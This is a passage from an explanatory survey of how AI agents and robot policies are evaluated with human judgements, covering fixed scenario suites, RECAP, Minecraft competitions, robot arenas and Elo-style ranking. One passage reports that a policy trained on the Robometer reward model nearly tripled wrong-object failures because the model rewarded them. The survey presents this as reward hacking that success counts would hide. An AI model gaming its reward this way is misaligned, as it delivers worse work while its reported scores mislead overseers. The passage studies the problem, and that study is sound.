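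The team calls the shift subtle and does not estimate its size. The direction of the shift suggests that the live results understate how much the BC+RL agent improved on the cloned agent. The shift could also make the agent look better relative to people than it is, since setters may have given human solvers harder instructions than they gave the agent.

The team addressed this problem by fixing the instructions in advance, as the Standardised Test Suite (STS) does. Hiding the agent's identity from setters would not solve it, because setters react to what they see the agent do. The team could have sorted the instructions by difficulty and compared success within each group, but somebody would have had to rate thousands of instructions.

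### Operators and robots

On a physical robot, the person who judges usually has less freedom. The researchers choose the task and define success, and an operator arranges the objects, starts the policy, watches the attempt and resets the scene. Nobody can make the task easier by rephrasing it. But an operator who knows which policy is running might put a cup in a slightly easier position or count an unclear result as a success.

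Conditions such as lighting and motor temperature can also drift during a session, according to *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection for robots. In the study's protocol, the operator arranges the objects from a diagram, and every policy then runs from the same arrangement under an anonymous label.

The criterion for success also needs thought, because operators care about more than whether the robot completes the task. Chen and colleagues built their humanoid's reward model to score progress, quality of execution and safety, which they describe as the criteria operators use to accept or reject an attempt. An operator might reasonably reject an attempt in which the robot bangs a plate on the table before setting it down, even though the robot completed the task.

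### Physical Intelligence's laundry, espresso and boxes

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. They used a method called RECAP to train $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, their vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements.

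RECAP uses human judgement mainly in the form of one label per episode, success or failure. The team turns this label into a reward of −1 for every step before the last, then 0 if the episode succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total remaining reward, which in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left.

The team then asks whether each action did better than expected. It compares the prediction at one moment with the prediction 50 steps later, and subtracts the 50 steps that the robot used:

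$$A_t=-50+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt needs another 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has come 100 steps closer in 50, so the advantage $A_t$ is +50. If a sleeve slips and the prediction rises to 1,100 instead, the advantage is −150. (The team rescales the values for each task, which this example ignores.)

The policy trains on both good and bad actions, labeled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. The team generally sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. When the robot runs, its input includes "Advantage: positive". Torne and colleagues similarly use prompts with high scores for speed or hygiene.

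People also take over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. The method automatically labels these corrections as positive, on the assumption that the expert's actions are good.

To test the policies, raters judged each episode on several aspects of quality, and the team combined their answers into a single success label. The paper doesn't describe hiding from the raters which policy they were judging. The team also measured throughput, the number of successes per hour.

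| Task | What counts as success | Time limit | Result after training with RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table | 200 seconds | Success above 90%, throughput up 50% over two rounds |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | The shirt correctly folded and stacked | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, success below 90% |
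| Double espresso | Every step completed without a critical mistake such as a spill | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |
| Cardboard box | A flat sheet turned into an assembled, labelled and stacked box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds, about 90% success at folding and labelling |
| One orange T-shirt, strict version | Folded with the collar centred and facing up | 200 seconds | 97% success after two rounds |

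The samples are large for robotics. The team used 300 evaluation episodes on four robots for T-shirts and shorts, and 450 for the varied laundry. At a success rate of 90%, 300 episodes give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The team also trained the next policy on these episodes.

Throughput combines speed and reliability, so it can rise when only one of them improves. A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten and takes three minutes per attempt achieves 18 successes an hour. If it learns to work twice as fast with the same success rate, its throughput doubles. The success rate also depends partly on speed, because an attempt fails when time runs out. Most failures in box assembly happened this way. For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already close to its maximum before the robot practised, so most of the improvement was in speed.

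The improvement may not be due to the learned value function, because the final policies had much more data than the starting policies, and for some tasks that data included expert corrections. The T-shirt task is a cleaner test because the team used only the robot's own attempts. The team also gave the same data to two other training methods, one of which weighted its imitation by advantages from the same value function. Both struggled to improve on the starting policy, so more data alone was not enough. This comparison shows the benefit of one way of using the value function, but it does not isolate the effect of the human labels.

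The two published accounts of the espresso result also can't describe the same improvement. Amin and colleagues report that failures fell by about half, while Physical Intelligence's web article about the work, *π\*0.6* (2025), claims that the success rate more than doubled. The final success rate was above 90%, so halving the failures means that the robot started above 80%, while doubling the successes means that it started below 50%. The article also claims over 90% success for all three applications, but the paper makes an exception for the varied laundry.

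The company's long demonstrations, including 13 hours of making espresso and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home, are good evidence that the robot can keep working. But they provide little evidence of how much RECAP contributed, because no other policy was run through the same long demonstrations.

### Evidence from other robots

Other researchers have since tried RECAP on their own tasks. *SOP* (2026), a paper on training robots while they work, tested a version of RECAP trained on one task at a time. This version succeeded in 86% of laundry trials and 75% of box trials, with 50 trials per task and standard errors of about 5 and 6 points. The tasks and equipment differ from Physical Intelligence's, so the lower figures do not contradict that company's results. Every policy that received further training beat the one it started from. The best results, between 94%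 and 98%, came from a method that learns from people's corrections instead of a value function.

Results on robotic chess were less encouraging. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), ordinary behavioural cloning succeeded 30% of the time, and three variants with advantage labels succeeded 30% to 31% of the time. After about twice as much training, cloning scored 32% and the variants scored 29% to 32%. Cloning with filtered data did slightly better at both stages. So a method that works well on laundry may add nothing on another task, even with a value function and plenty of recorded attempts.

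The number of trials needed to show an improvement depends on its size. In *RoboReward* (2026), reinforcement learning with a learned reward raised success at picking up and placing a toy monkey from 5% to 50%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the exact size of each gain is uncertain, but a rise from 1 success to 10, or from 2 to 16, is very unlikely to be luck.

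Smaller improvements are harder to confirm. *ARS* (2026), which presents a system for generating robot rewards, tested a robot that fastens three screws on the back of a washing machine. A trial counted as a success only if a human evaluator confirmed that all three screws were fastened, and any trial that ran out of time failed automatically. The success rate was 81.5% without labels for the final outcome in the training data and 84.0% with them, with 200 trials per policy. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.597$).

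The researchers would have needed about 3,600 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Even then, they would have compared only two particular policies. They trained each policy once because robot trials take so long, and a second training run might have changed the result by more than 2.5 points.

A success rate alone can also hide a serious problem. *CriticHack* (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on Robometer, a learned reward model for robots. In each of 120 rounds, the robot ran the starting policy, a policy trained on Robometer and a policy trained on a reward for completing the task. The order was random so that a change in the lighting, for instance, could not consistently favour one of them. The researchers chose their main measure, how often the robot handled the wrong object, before the first trial.

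| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training with Robometer as the reward model, the robot's success rate rose by 6.7 points, which could easily be chance with 120 trials. Wrong-object failures nearly tripled, because the policy could get a higher reward by picking up the wrong object. On the starting policy's trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes only 0.34. An operator who recorded only success or failure would have reported a modest improvement and missed the reward hacking.

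## Rating recorded behaviour on a fixed set of scenarios

In live evaluation, setters invent their own instructions, so no two agents face the same test. The Interactive Agents Team built its Standardised Test Suite (STS) to remove that difference. Every agent gets the same instructions in the same rooms and acts with nobody else playing. Raters judge the recordings later.

The team had used a similar method two years earlier for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. It replayed a recorded setter's words and movements, let an agent act as solver, and had raters skip back and forth through the resulting episodes. It collected around 10,000 rated episodes per agent. The STS uses about a sixth as many, on scenarios that the team picked in advance and reuses for every agent.

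### From a recording to a score

In one recorded Playhouse episode, a setter told another person to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* uses this scenario to illustrate the procedure.

To build the suite, the team picked ten scenarios for each of 16 categories from a month of recordings in which pairs of people played from prompts. It had used none of these recordings for training. The team could filter the recordings quickly for categories that matched the prompts, but had to search harder for the others. Within each category it aimed for a range of difficulty, judged by intuition, and included easy scenarios so that the suite could also separate weak agents from very weak ones.

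The simulator then restores the room and replays the recording up to a takeover point. During the replay, the agent receives what the human solver saw and heard but does not act, and the system records the human's actions as the agent's own. Every agent therefore reaches the takeover point with the same history.

In the candle scenario, the agent takes control once it has heard the instruction. The team could also set a later takeover point, such as when the human player walked up to a shelf. After taking over, the agent chooses its own actions for a fixed length of time, and the result is called a continuation.

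The team records ten continuations per scenario because an agent draws its actions at random from its policy and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The Playhouse's physics also varies slightly between runs. In one continuation, the agent picks up the pillow in front of the table and touches the correct candle with it. In another, it picks up the yellow candle and touches a nearby cushion. The team reads the second attempt as showing that the agent understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not how the parts of the instruction fitted together.

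Raters watch each continuation and mark only the first success or the first failure, whichever comes first. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the continuation counts as a failure. An agent that touches the yellow candle with the pillow by mistake and then touches the right candle would presumably fail. A live setter, who gives a verdict at the end of the interaction, might well accept the correction.

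The rule also ignores whatever happens after the first success, so an agent could touch the right candle, then sweep both candles off the table, and still be counted as successful. *SIMA 2* separately measures whether agents stay still after a task, as a sign that they recognise when they have finished.

The agent's score is the percentage of its continuations that raters marked as successes. Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, and there are ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, which makes 1,600 continuations per agent.

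### What ten attempts can and cannot settle

Repeated attempts reduce the random variation in a score, but they do not make up for having only 160 scenarios. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the scenarios and 30% of the time on the other half, its expected score is 60%. If the team ran the same suite again, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. If it drew 160 new scenarios of the same kind, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, and even unlimited attempts at each scenario would only reduce this to 2.4. The 1-point error is the right one for comparing agents on this suite, while the 2.6-point error applies to claims about how well an agent follows Playhouse instructions in general.

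The ten attempts also help expose guessing. The team tested a version of its cloned agent that received no images. It failed almost completely at following instructions but did reasonably well at answering questions, presumably because it had learned which answers are common and because many questions have only a few possible answers. The overall score gives full credit for lucky guesses, and the team left a penalty for guessing to future work. But if an agent answers the same yes-or-no question correctly five times out of ten, it is probably guessing. An agent that always says "yes" is harder to detect this way because it will be right either every time or never.

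Results by category can show researchers where to work next. For example, most of the team's agents were bad at arranging objects, while its best agent was very good at yes-or-no questions. The markers also record when each success happened, so the team can compare how fast agents finish.

### How much human time it saves

Judging an agent on the STS took less than a sixth of the human time needed for live evaluation. Live evaluation took roughly 183 hours of play per agent, so the STS figure would come to about 30 hours, or a little over a minute per continuation. Raters save time because they don't have to think of an instruction or wait for the agent to act, and they can skip to the part of the video that matters.

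With 25% fewer raters, the team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month. This comparison presumably leaves out the work of finding the scenarios, which the team does once for each version of the suite. By the time it published the method, the team had tested over 500 agents and raised its STS score by 24%.

The speed matters mainly because it lets researchers test small changes. A team that can run live evaluation on only a few agents a month has to guess which changes in data or architecture are worth testing. The STS was a reasonable substitute for this purpose, since it ranked agents much as live evaluation did (rank correlation 0.81).

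The team also hoped to automate the ratings. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) later trained a model to judge success. Its training data was 546,887 recorded interactions, including STS episodes with their human verdicts.

### Scenarios meant to challenge the agent

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced a harder suite of 162 scenarios, taken from episodes in which people were told to challenge an agent with instructions or questions they thought it would struggle with. Each agent again made ten attempts at each scenario, producing 1,620 continuations.

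Some instructions require the agent to work out what the setter means, such as "Bring me 2 water swimming objects". Others require planning, such as building a tower of white objects or forming a triangle from three books. Another resembles the candle scenario but is more ambiguous: "Hit the candle using the pillow which is left of airplane". Either the candle or the pillow could be the object left of the aeroplane, so two raters could reasonably disagree about the same continuation.

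A few scenarios may be impossible. For example, setters asked the agent to eat two fruits and to break a plate, and it is unclear what an avatar in the Playhouse would have to do to pass. A scenario that no agent can pass lowers every score without helping to tell the agents apart.

The BC+RL agent did significantly better on this suite than the agent trained only by behavioural cloning. It has 71 million parameters but also beat a cloned agent with 165 million, so reinforcement learning on the learned reward improved the agent more than making the network over twice as large. The BC+RL agent finished faster too. An agent trained on programmed rewards for six scripted probe tasks scored poorly on the same scenarios.

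The team then trained both kinds of agent at four sizes, from 5 million to 165 million parameters, scaling the reward model along with the BC+RL agent. The BC+RL agent performed better at every size and kept improving as it grew, so its advantage is unlikely to be an accident of one network size.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the suite probably favours the BC+RL agent in two ways.

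People designed the instructions to trip up the agent they were interacting with, which the team had trained by imitation. The team also looked for candidate scenarios in moments when a second person took control from a failing agent. The suite therefore concentrates on the weaknesses of cloned agents, and an agent that was equally good overall but had different weaknesses would tend to score higher. The comparison with the larger cloned agent helps only a little, because that agent also learned by imitation and probably had many of the same weaknesses. Live evaluation is better evidence, since its setters could ask for anything that fitted their prompts, and they too reported more success with the BC+RL agent.

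The average score also depends on the mix of scenarios. In about 40 of the 162, the agent has to answer a question, and in the rest it has to perform a physical action. Reinforcement learning improved physical actions much more than answers. If training added 20 points on physical tasks and 4 on questions, the average over this suite would rise by 16 points, compared with 12 if the suite had equal numbers of both.

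### Building towers in two rounds

The team also used recorded scenarios to evaluate the agents from its tower-building experiment. Setters in that experiment got the prompt "Ask the agent to build a tower" and added their own details, such as which objects to use or where to build.

The first round used 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent. The second added 66,000 with the first-round agent, and the team trained the second reward model on the marks from both rounds. The team then tested each agent on a suite of tower scenarios taken from episodes outside the training data, and DeepMind published the success rates.

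| Who built the towers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| Agent after the first round | 57% |
| Agent after the second round | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The second agent outscored people by 11 points at building a tower of blocks. That is striking for an agent that began by copying people, but this was only one task, and the agent still failed more than a quarter of the time. People failed in nearly four out of ten attempts, so their score is a low standard for such a simple task.

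The reason the second round helped is less clear, because two changes could explain it. The new marks concerned the first-round agent's own behaviour, which the original reward model had not been trained on. The second reward model also had more than twice as much data, with 121,000 episodes instead of 55,000. The first explanation is the one we would expect from the method, and it fits with Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which sometimes learned only half the game when people gave all their judgements at the start. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to collect another 66,000 episodes with the original cloned agent and train on those instead.

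The team started both agents, and both reward models, from the weights of the cloned agent. So the second agent's extra 15 points came from what the second reward model had learned or from chance in training, not from further training of the first-round agent.

The team calls the experiment a proof of concept. They also tried the cycle on a question-answering task, naming objects. The paper's sentence about this attempt is incomplete, but it links it to the generally smaller gains on questions, which suggests that the cycle worked less well on this task.

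### Two agents that looked equal

The team also used the STS to compare a solver trained with setter replay to one trained with a learned setter, an agent that imitates human setters and was kept fixed while the solver trained.

| Test | Result for the solver trained with a learned setter |
|---|---|
| Live evaluation | About as good as the solver trained with setter replay |
| Original STS scenarios | About as good |
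| Scenarios meant to challenge the agent | Significantly worse |

The third result shows that the solver had missed something. A researcher who saw only the first two results would conclude that learned setters work just as well.

The equal scores on the original scenarios suggest but do not prove that difficult instructions caused the difference in scores on the harder ones. The original scenarios came from people playing with each other, while the harder ones came from people playing with an agent, so the two suites may differ in more than difficulty.

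A learned setter has to give instructions that make sense, that the solver can carry out in the room, and that vary enough to be useful practice. A setter that imitates people may mostly ask for ordinary things, which would give its solver little practice with hard requests. The team did not test this, but it would explain the pattern.

Live evaluation could miss such a difference. Suppose both solvers succeed on 95% of ordinary instructions, but one succeeds on 60% of hard instructions and the other on 45%. If one live instruction in ten is hard, the solvers score 91.5% and 90% overall, and variation between setters could easily hide that 1.5-point gap. On a suite of only hard instructions, the gap is 15 points.

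The choice of scenarios therefore determines which improvements researchers can see. A team trying to build a more capable agent has good reason to care about the larger gap of 15 points on hard instructions. But if people rarely ask for anything difficult, that gap will make little difference to them, and the live scores will more accurately reflect how useful the agent is to them.

### A setter who stops responding

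From the takeover point on, the setter stands still and says nothing. The team did not keep replaying the setter's recorded movements and words because they were responses to the original solver and would seldom make sense for a different one. For instance, if the original solver had picked up the wrong candle, the setter might have said "no, the other one", which would confuse an agent that was already holding the pillow.

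Because the setter is motionless, these scenarios can't test interactions that need two active players. The agent's questions go unanswered, as with setter replay, and it can't hand over an object because the setter won't take it. Seven of the 162 harder instructions still ask the agent to hand something over, such as a violet candle. For these, raters can presumably judge only whether the agent brought the object and offered it.

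The team suggests splitting a conversation into several scenarios, each of which tests the agent's next remark after a recorded exchange. But each scenario starts from the recording, whereas in a real conversation the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier remarks. A poor early question may lead to an exchange that nobody recorded. A learned setter could respond after the takeover instead, but the evaluation would then depend partly on how well that setter imitates people.

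### Restoring the world exactly

The simulator must restore the Playhouse to exactly the state it was in at the takeover point. The team found that the software for this took significant engineering effort to build and maintain, and more as the Playhouse became more complex. They think the same approach is probably impractical outside simulation. An operator can put a real pillow back roughly where it was, but its folds will differ, and the robot's grip may differ too.

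Researchers have recently tried to get round this by replacing the real robot trial with a generated video. Wan and colleagues describe VeoEval, which runs a robot's policy inside a learned video simulator. The simulator generates what the robot's cameras would see as the policy acts, and a person judges whether the robot succeeds in the video. Researchers can use it to test ordinary conditions, unfamiliar ones and situations chosen to provoke failure, without arranging any objects by hand.

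The accuracy of the judgement then depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the model shows a gripper lifting a pillow that would have slipped in reality, a careful rater will mark a success and the policy will look better than it is. In GigaWorld-1, another system in the survey, annotators rate generated videos on a four-level scale that combines task success with how faithful the video is. This highlights the problem, but because the scale gives a single number, a low rating does not show whether the policy or the video model is at fault.

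### Why equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability

An STS score depends on how many scenarios of each difficulty the suite contains. The team gives the example of agents whose scores rise from 40% to 60% as they master easy and medium scenarios, then level off because the remaining scenarios are much harder. The agents may still be improving, but not yet by enough to pass any of those scenarios. If an agent then passed a group of similar scenarios all at once, it would seem to have improved suddenly.

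The team's remedy is to include enough scenarios of medium difficulty and to watch for plateaus. It can also add new versions of the suite while still scoring agents on the old ones, so results stay comparable over time. It needed a new version fairly soon because its agents had already reached about the level of the average human player on the first one.

Heavy use of one suite creates another problem, which the team does not discuss. When researchers compare 500 agents on the same 160 scenarios and keep the designs that score best, they also select for luck. If all 500 agents were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1 point, the top agent would still score about 3 points above the average. Such luck cannot explain a 24% improvement, but it could account for many of the small gains that led to it. New scenarios help somewhat, because designs that merely suited the old suite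 should lose their advantage.

Researchers outside DeepMind cannot easily repeat these tests. DeepMind has not released the Playhouse environment, the recordings or the rating tools, and the raters work through its internal systems. Other groups can copy the design of the STS, but they need their own scenarios and raters, and their scores will not be comparable with DeepMind's.

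## Comparing two agents side by side and ranking them

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which two robot policies each pushed a drawer most of the way shut. One went straight to the drawer. The other turned to some plastic food halfway through, then went back to the drawer. A strict success test would fail both policies and a lenient one would pass both, but the person running the trial readily preferred the first.

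Evaluators often ask for a preference like this instead of a success-or-failure verdict. A preference can reflect partial success, speed, style and safety. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that a single success-or-failure label is not enough for robots, whose behaviour also differs in progress, safety and quality of execution. The rater also doesn't need an absolute standard set in advance, such as how far a drawer must close. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons as training data for similar reasons.

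A ranking doesn't show whether any of the agents is good. A robot that breaks half the plates it handles will rank above one that breaks them all. The scores used for ranking also depend on which agents took part, so an agent's score can rise simply because weaker agents joined.

### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 asked teams to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft: finding a cave, making a beautiful waterfall, penning animals in a village, and building a house in the village's style. None of the tasks came with a reward function, and a program cannot easily check, for example, whether a waterfall is beautiful. The original proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), contrasts these tasks with those of a sister contest, MineRL Diamond, which had known rewards. In that contest, a program could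 easily check whether a player had obtained a diamond.

The organisers gave the teams recordings of people doing the tasks and a baseline agent trained on those recordings by behavioural cloning. The organisers later ran the submitted agents in a fixed set of test worlds. Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the one that did better. TrueSkill, a statistical rating system, turned these choices into a score for each agent on each task, and the scores across the four tasks decided the winners.

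Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the 2021 ranking took thousands of comparisons. Even so, they thought a second evaluation might well reorder the top three teams, which averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. The rating of one agent on one task typically had a standard deviation of about 0.7.

First place also depended heavily on one task. The winning team, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and close to zero on the other tasks. It would have come fourth without the waterfall task.

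Before averaging, the organisers rescaled each task's scores as $(x-\mu)/\max(\sigma,1)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across agents. Keeping the denominator at 1 or above avoids magnifying trivial differences when all the agents are about equally bad, as they were at building houses. If $\sigma$ were 0.1, dividing by it would make differences ten times larger.

The competitions give little evidence that learning from human judgements worked better than imitation. In 2021, the second-placed team trained its agent only on the recordings, using a more sophisticated imitation method than the baseline's. KAIROS combined hand-written routines, a navigation policy trained by imitation, and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images.

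The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons but ran out of time to collect them from people. Instead, its program generated the labels. It always marked clips of people as better than clips of the agent, and later moments as better than earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these labels correctly on every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the agent it had trained by imitation. The labels were too crude for this to be a good test of human feedback, but the result shows that a reward model can predict its labels well without helping to train the agent.

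In 2022, two teams tried to learn a reward from people's comparisons. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports the scores, some of which appear below.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two expert players | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp, the winning entry | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
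| Behavioural-cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS, learning from preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt, learning from preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Neither team beat the baseline on average, but both did slightly better at building houses. The gaps are small, so these agents were probably about as good as the cloned agent.

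This is only weak evidence against learned rewards. The rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, whereas the Playhouse reward model learned from over five million marks. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort getting a pretrained Minecraft model to work with reinforcement learning software. GoUp won by writing scripts for the things its members could describe, such as building a wall, and training networks for the rest, such as recognising a cave.

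The organisers included two expert players and a random agent, which partly made up for the lack of an absolute standard. GoUp took first place but clearly did not play at expert level, since its average is closer to the baseline's than to either expert's.

Judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The 2022 results came from 3,049 valid answers by 65 crowdworkers. The agents may have differed more in the second year, but the organisers had also switched from contractors to crowdworkers. The organisers required a written reason for each choice, which helped them find and remove 417 poor answers.

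### Robot policies at seven institutions

In Minecraft, two agents can start in identical worlds. Physical laboratories are hard to match because their lighting, furniture and camera positions differ. RoboArena, a system by Atreya and colleagues, therefore requires matching conditions only within each pair of attempts.

Seven academic institutions took part, all with the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers running them. The evaluator arranges objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies, restoring the scene in between. The evaluator then gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice in writing.

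RoboArena also avoids a problem with live evaluation in the Playhouse, where setters gave weaker agents easier instructions. Both policies get the same instruction, and the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. Evaluators can still make their tasks harder as robots improve without favouring either policy.

Preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons. In many of these, the evaluator gave both attempts the same score but still preferred one, for instance because the other policy had dropped the object and had to pick it up again. The scores are still useful because they show roughly how much of the task each policy completed.

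The researchers collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they had the evaluator run and score the other five policies on the same task after each comparison. This produced seven attempts at each of 612 tasks, or 4,284 in total. They then ranked the policies by average progress score across all these attempts and used this as the reference ranking.

The rankings from paired comparisons correlated better with this reference than the results of a conventional evaluation, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. In random subsets of the data, about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

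The test somewhat favours RoboArena, however. Two out of every seven attempts in the reference came from RoboArena's comparisons, and the rest used the same scenes, instructions and evaluators. The conventional evaluation had to predict results on tasks it did not contain. That is reasonable, because a general-purpose policy should cope with tasks that nobody standardised, but new tasks at new sites would have made a fairer reference for both methods. The correlation is also based on only seven policies.

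The top policy, $\pi_0$-FAST-DROID, was still far from reliable. According to a language model's summary of the evaluators' comments, it froze after a failed first attempt and carried an object to its destination without letting go. The policy also moved when told to "do absolutely nothing".

Because RoboArena's evaluators choose their own scenes, it is difficult to change one condition, such as the camera angle, and measure its effect. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller, targeted tests for that purpose. They did not test how well the system would withstand evaluators who deliberately gave false answers. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested reward models against RoboArena's recorded judgements.

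### Videos from simulated copies of real scenes

With a physical robot, someone still has to reset the scene after every attempt. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the attempts into simulation, so people only had to watch the videos.

The software starts from a recording of a real robot. It cuts the objects out of one frame, generates a 3D model of each and works out where the camera was. It then fills in the background and tunes the simulated arm to move like the real one. Policies trained on real robots attempt the recorded task in this simulation.

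Crowdworkers watched two unnamed policies side by side, both starting from identical conditions. They had to describe what each robot did before choosing the better one or calling a tie. The researchers found that requiring these descriptions made the judgements more accurate. To qualify, each worker had to judge at least eight of ten obvious pairs correctly.

The team collected 8,749 comparisons of six policies in 70 simulated scenes, and $\pi_0$ and X-VLA came out ahead of the other four. The six policies form 15 pairs, with an average of about 583 comparisons each. RoboArena's seven policies form 21 pairs, with an average of only about 29 comparisons each. Judgements are cheaper to collect from videos.

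The extra judgements add less information than one might expect from the totals, because there are only 1,050 combinations of a scene and a pair of policies, and people judged each about eight times on average. The repeats reduce the effect of careless or unusual raters but, as in the STS, they are not a substitute for testing more scenes.

The policies may also behave differently in simulation than on a real robot. Jangir and colleagues checked this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and the third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging but cannot confirm a ranking of six policies. The simulator also reproduces fine contact poorly, such as pushing a charger into a socket, and the policies had no wrist cameras. The human ranking is therefore better evidence about simple handling tasks than about precise work.

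### From wins to a ranking

Suppose a new agent wins 60 out of 100 comparisons with an old one, with no ties. The Bradley–Terry model puts the difference between their scores at the log-odds of winning:

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}=0.41.$$

Elo ratings express the same difference on a larger scale. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400 gives a lead of about 70 points.

A hundred comparisons do not pin this down very well. The approximate 95% interval for the win rate is

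$$0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{100}},$$

which runs from about 50% to 70%. In Elo terms, the lead could be almost nothing or almost 150 points. Cutting the interval to half its width would take 400 comparisons.

With more agents, the model finds the set of scores that best fits all the results together. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two score differences add up to 0.81, and the model predicts that A will beat C in 69% of comparisons. It can therefore rank agents that have never been compared directly. This helps in RoboArena, where 29 comparisons of one pair would provide little evidence on their own. But the prediction assumes that a single score per agent is enough, and it can fail if A's strengths are also C's strengths.

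Jangir and colleagues left out ties when fitting the model. Suppose two agents tie in 90 of 100 comparisons and one wins the other ten by 6 to 4. Without the ties, the estimated lead is again 70 Elo points, though with a much wider interval. If each tie counts as half a win for both agents, the lead is only 7 points. The 70-point lead describes who wins when people see a difference, while the 7-point lead also reflects how rarely they see one. The share of ties is worth reporting alongside either number.

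Researchers can save robot time by choosing carefully which policies to compare. Once one policy has beaten another 30 times out of 30, comparing them again adds little information. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a newer robot arena, proposes focusing trials on pairs whose order is still uncertain.

### When tasks and sites differ

The interval above treats the 100 comparisons as independent and made under the same conditions. If they come from several laboratories, the mix of tasks can change the result.

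Two laboratories can correctly rank the same two agents in opposite orders if they test different mixes of tasks. For example, the new agent might win 80% of comparisons that involve cloth and 40% of those that involve picking up solid objects. At a laboratory that tests equal numbers of both, it wins 60% overall and ranks above the old agent. At a laboratory where only one task in ten involves cloth, it wins 44% and ranks below the old agent.

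A policy's rank can depend on the tasks and scenes used in the comparison. In RoboArena, the top policy was good at moving single objects and covering things with cloth, but it lost or tied most comparisons that involved tools. In RobotArena ∞, people ranked X-VLA near the top in scenes copied from one robot dataset, but automated scoring gave it 0% in scenes from another, where the best policy scored 19%.

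Difficulty matters even when no policy is a specialist. If a task is very easy or very hard, both policies will usually succeed or both will fail, and the evaluator has little to go on. To allow for this, Atreya and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that comparisons fall into hidden task types, and that policy $A$ solves a task of type $t$ with probability

$$q_{A,t}=\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t).$$

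Here $\theta_A$ is the policy's general ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of the task type, and $\psi_{A,t}$ allows the policy to be unusually good or bad at it. The probability that $A$ solves the task and $B$ does not, averaged over task types with shares $\nu_t$, is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_t \nu_t\,q_{A,t}\,(1-q_{B,t}).$$

Two policies whose abilities differ by 1 might solve a task of medium difficulty 62% and 38% of the time, so exactly one of them would succeed in 53% of comparisons. On a much harder task, with $\tau_t$ raised by 3, their success rates would drop to 7.6% and 2.9%, and exactly one would succeed in only 10% of comparisons.

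If evaluators choose at random in the remaining cases, the better policy wins 62% of comparisons on the medium task and 52% on the hard one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would convert these win rates into leads of 87 and 16 Elo points, although the difference in ability is the same. If evaluators at a site prefer difficult tasks, the policies would look nearly equal there.

The extended model learns the task types from the preferences alone. It matched the reference ranking better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and Elo did. However, its estimates for individual task types deserve less trust than its overall ranking. The default setting has 60 task types, which with seven policies means fitting more than 500 parameters to 612 comparisons. A penalty on large values keeps the fit stable, but the data can't establish how good each policy is at each type.

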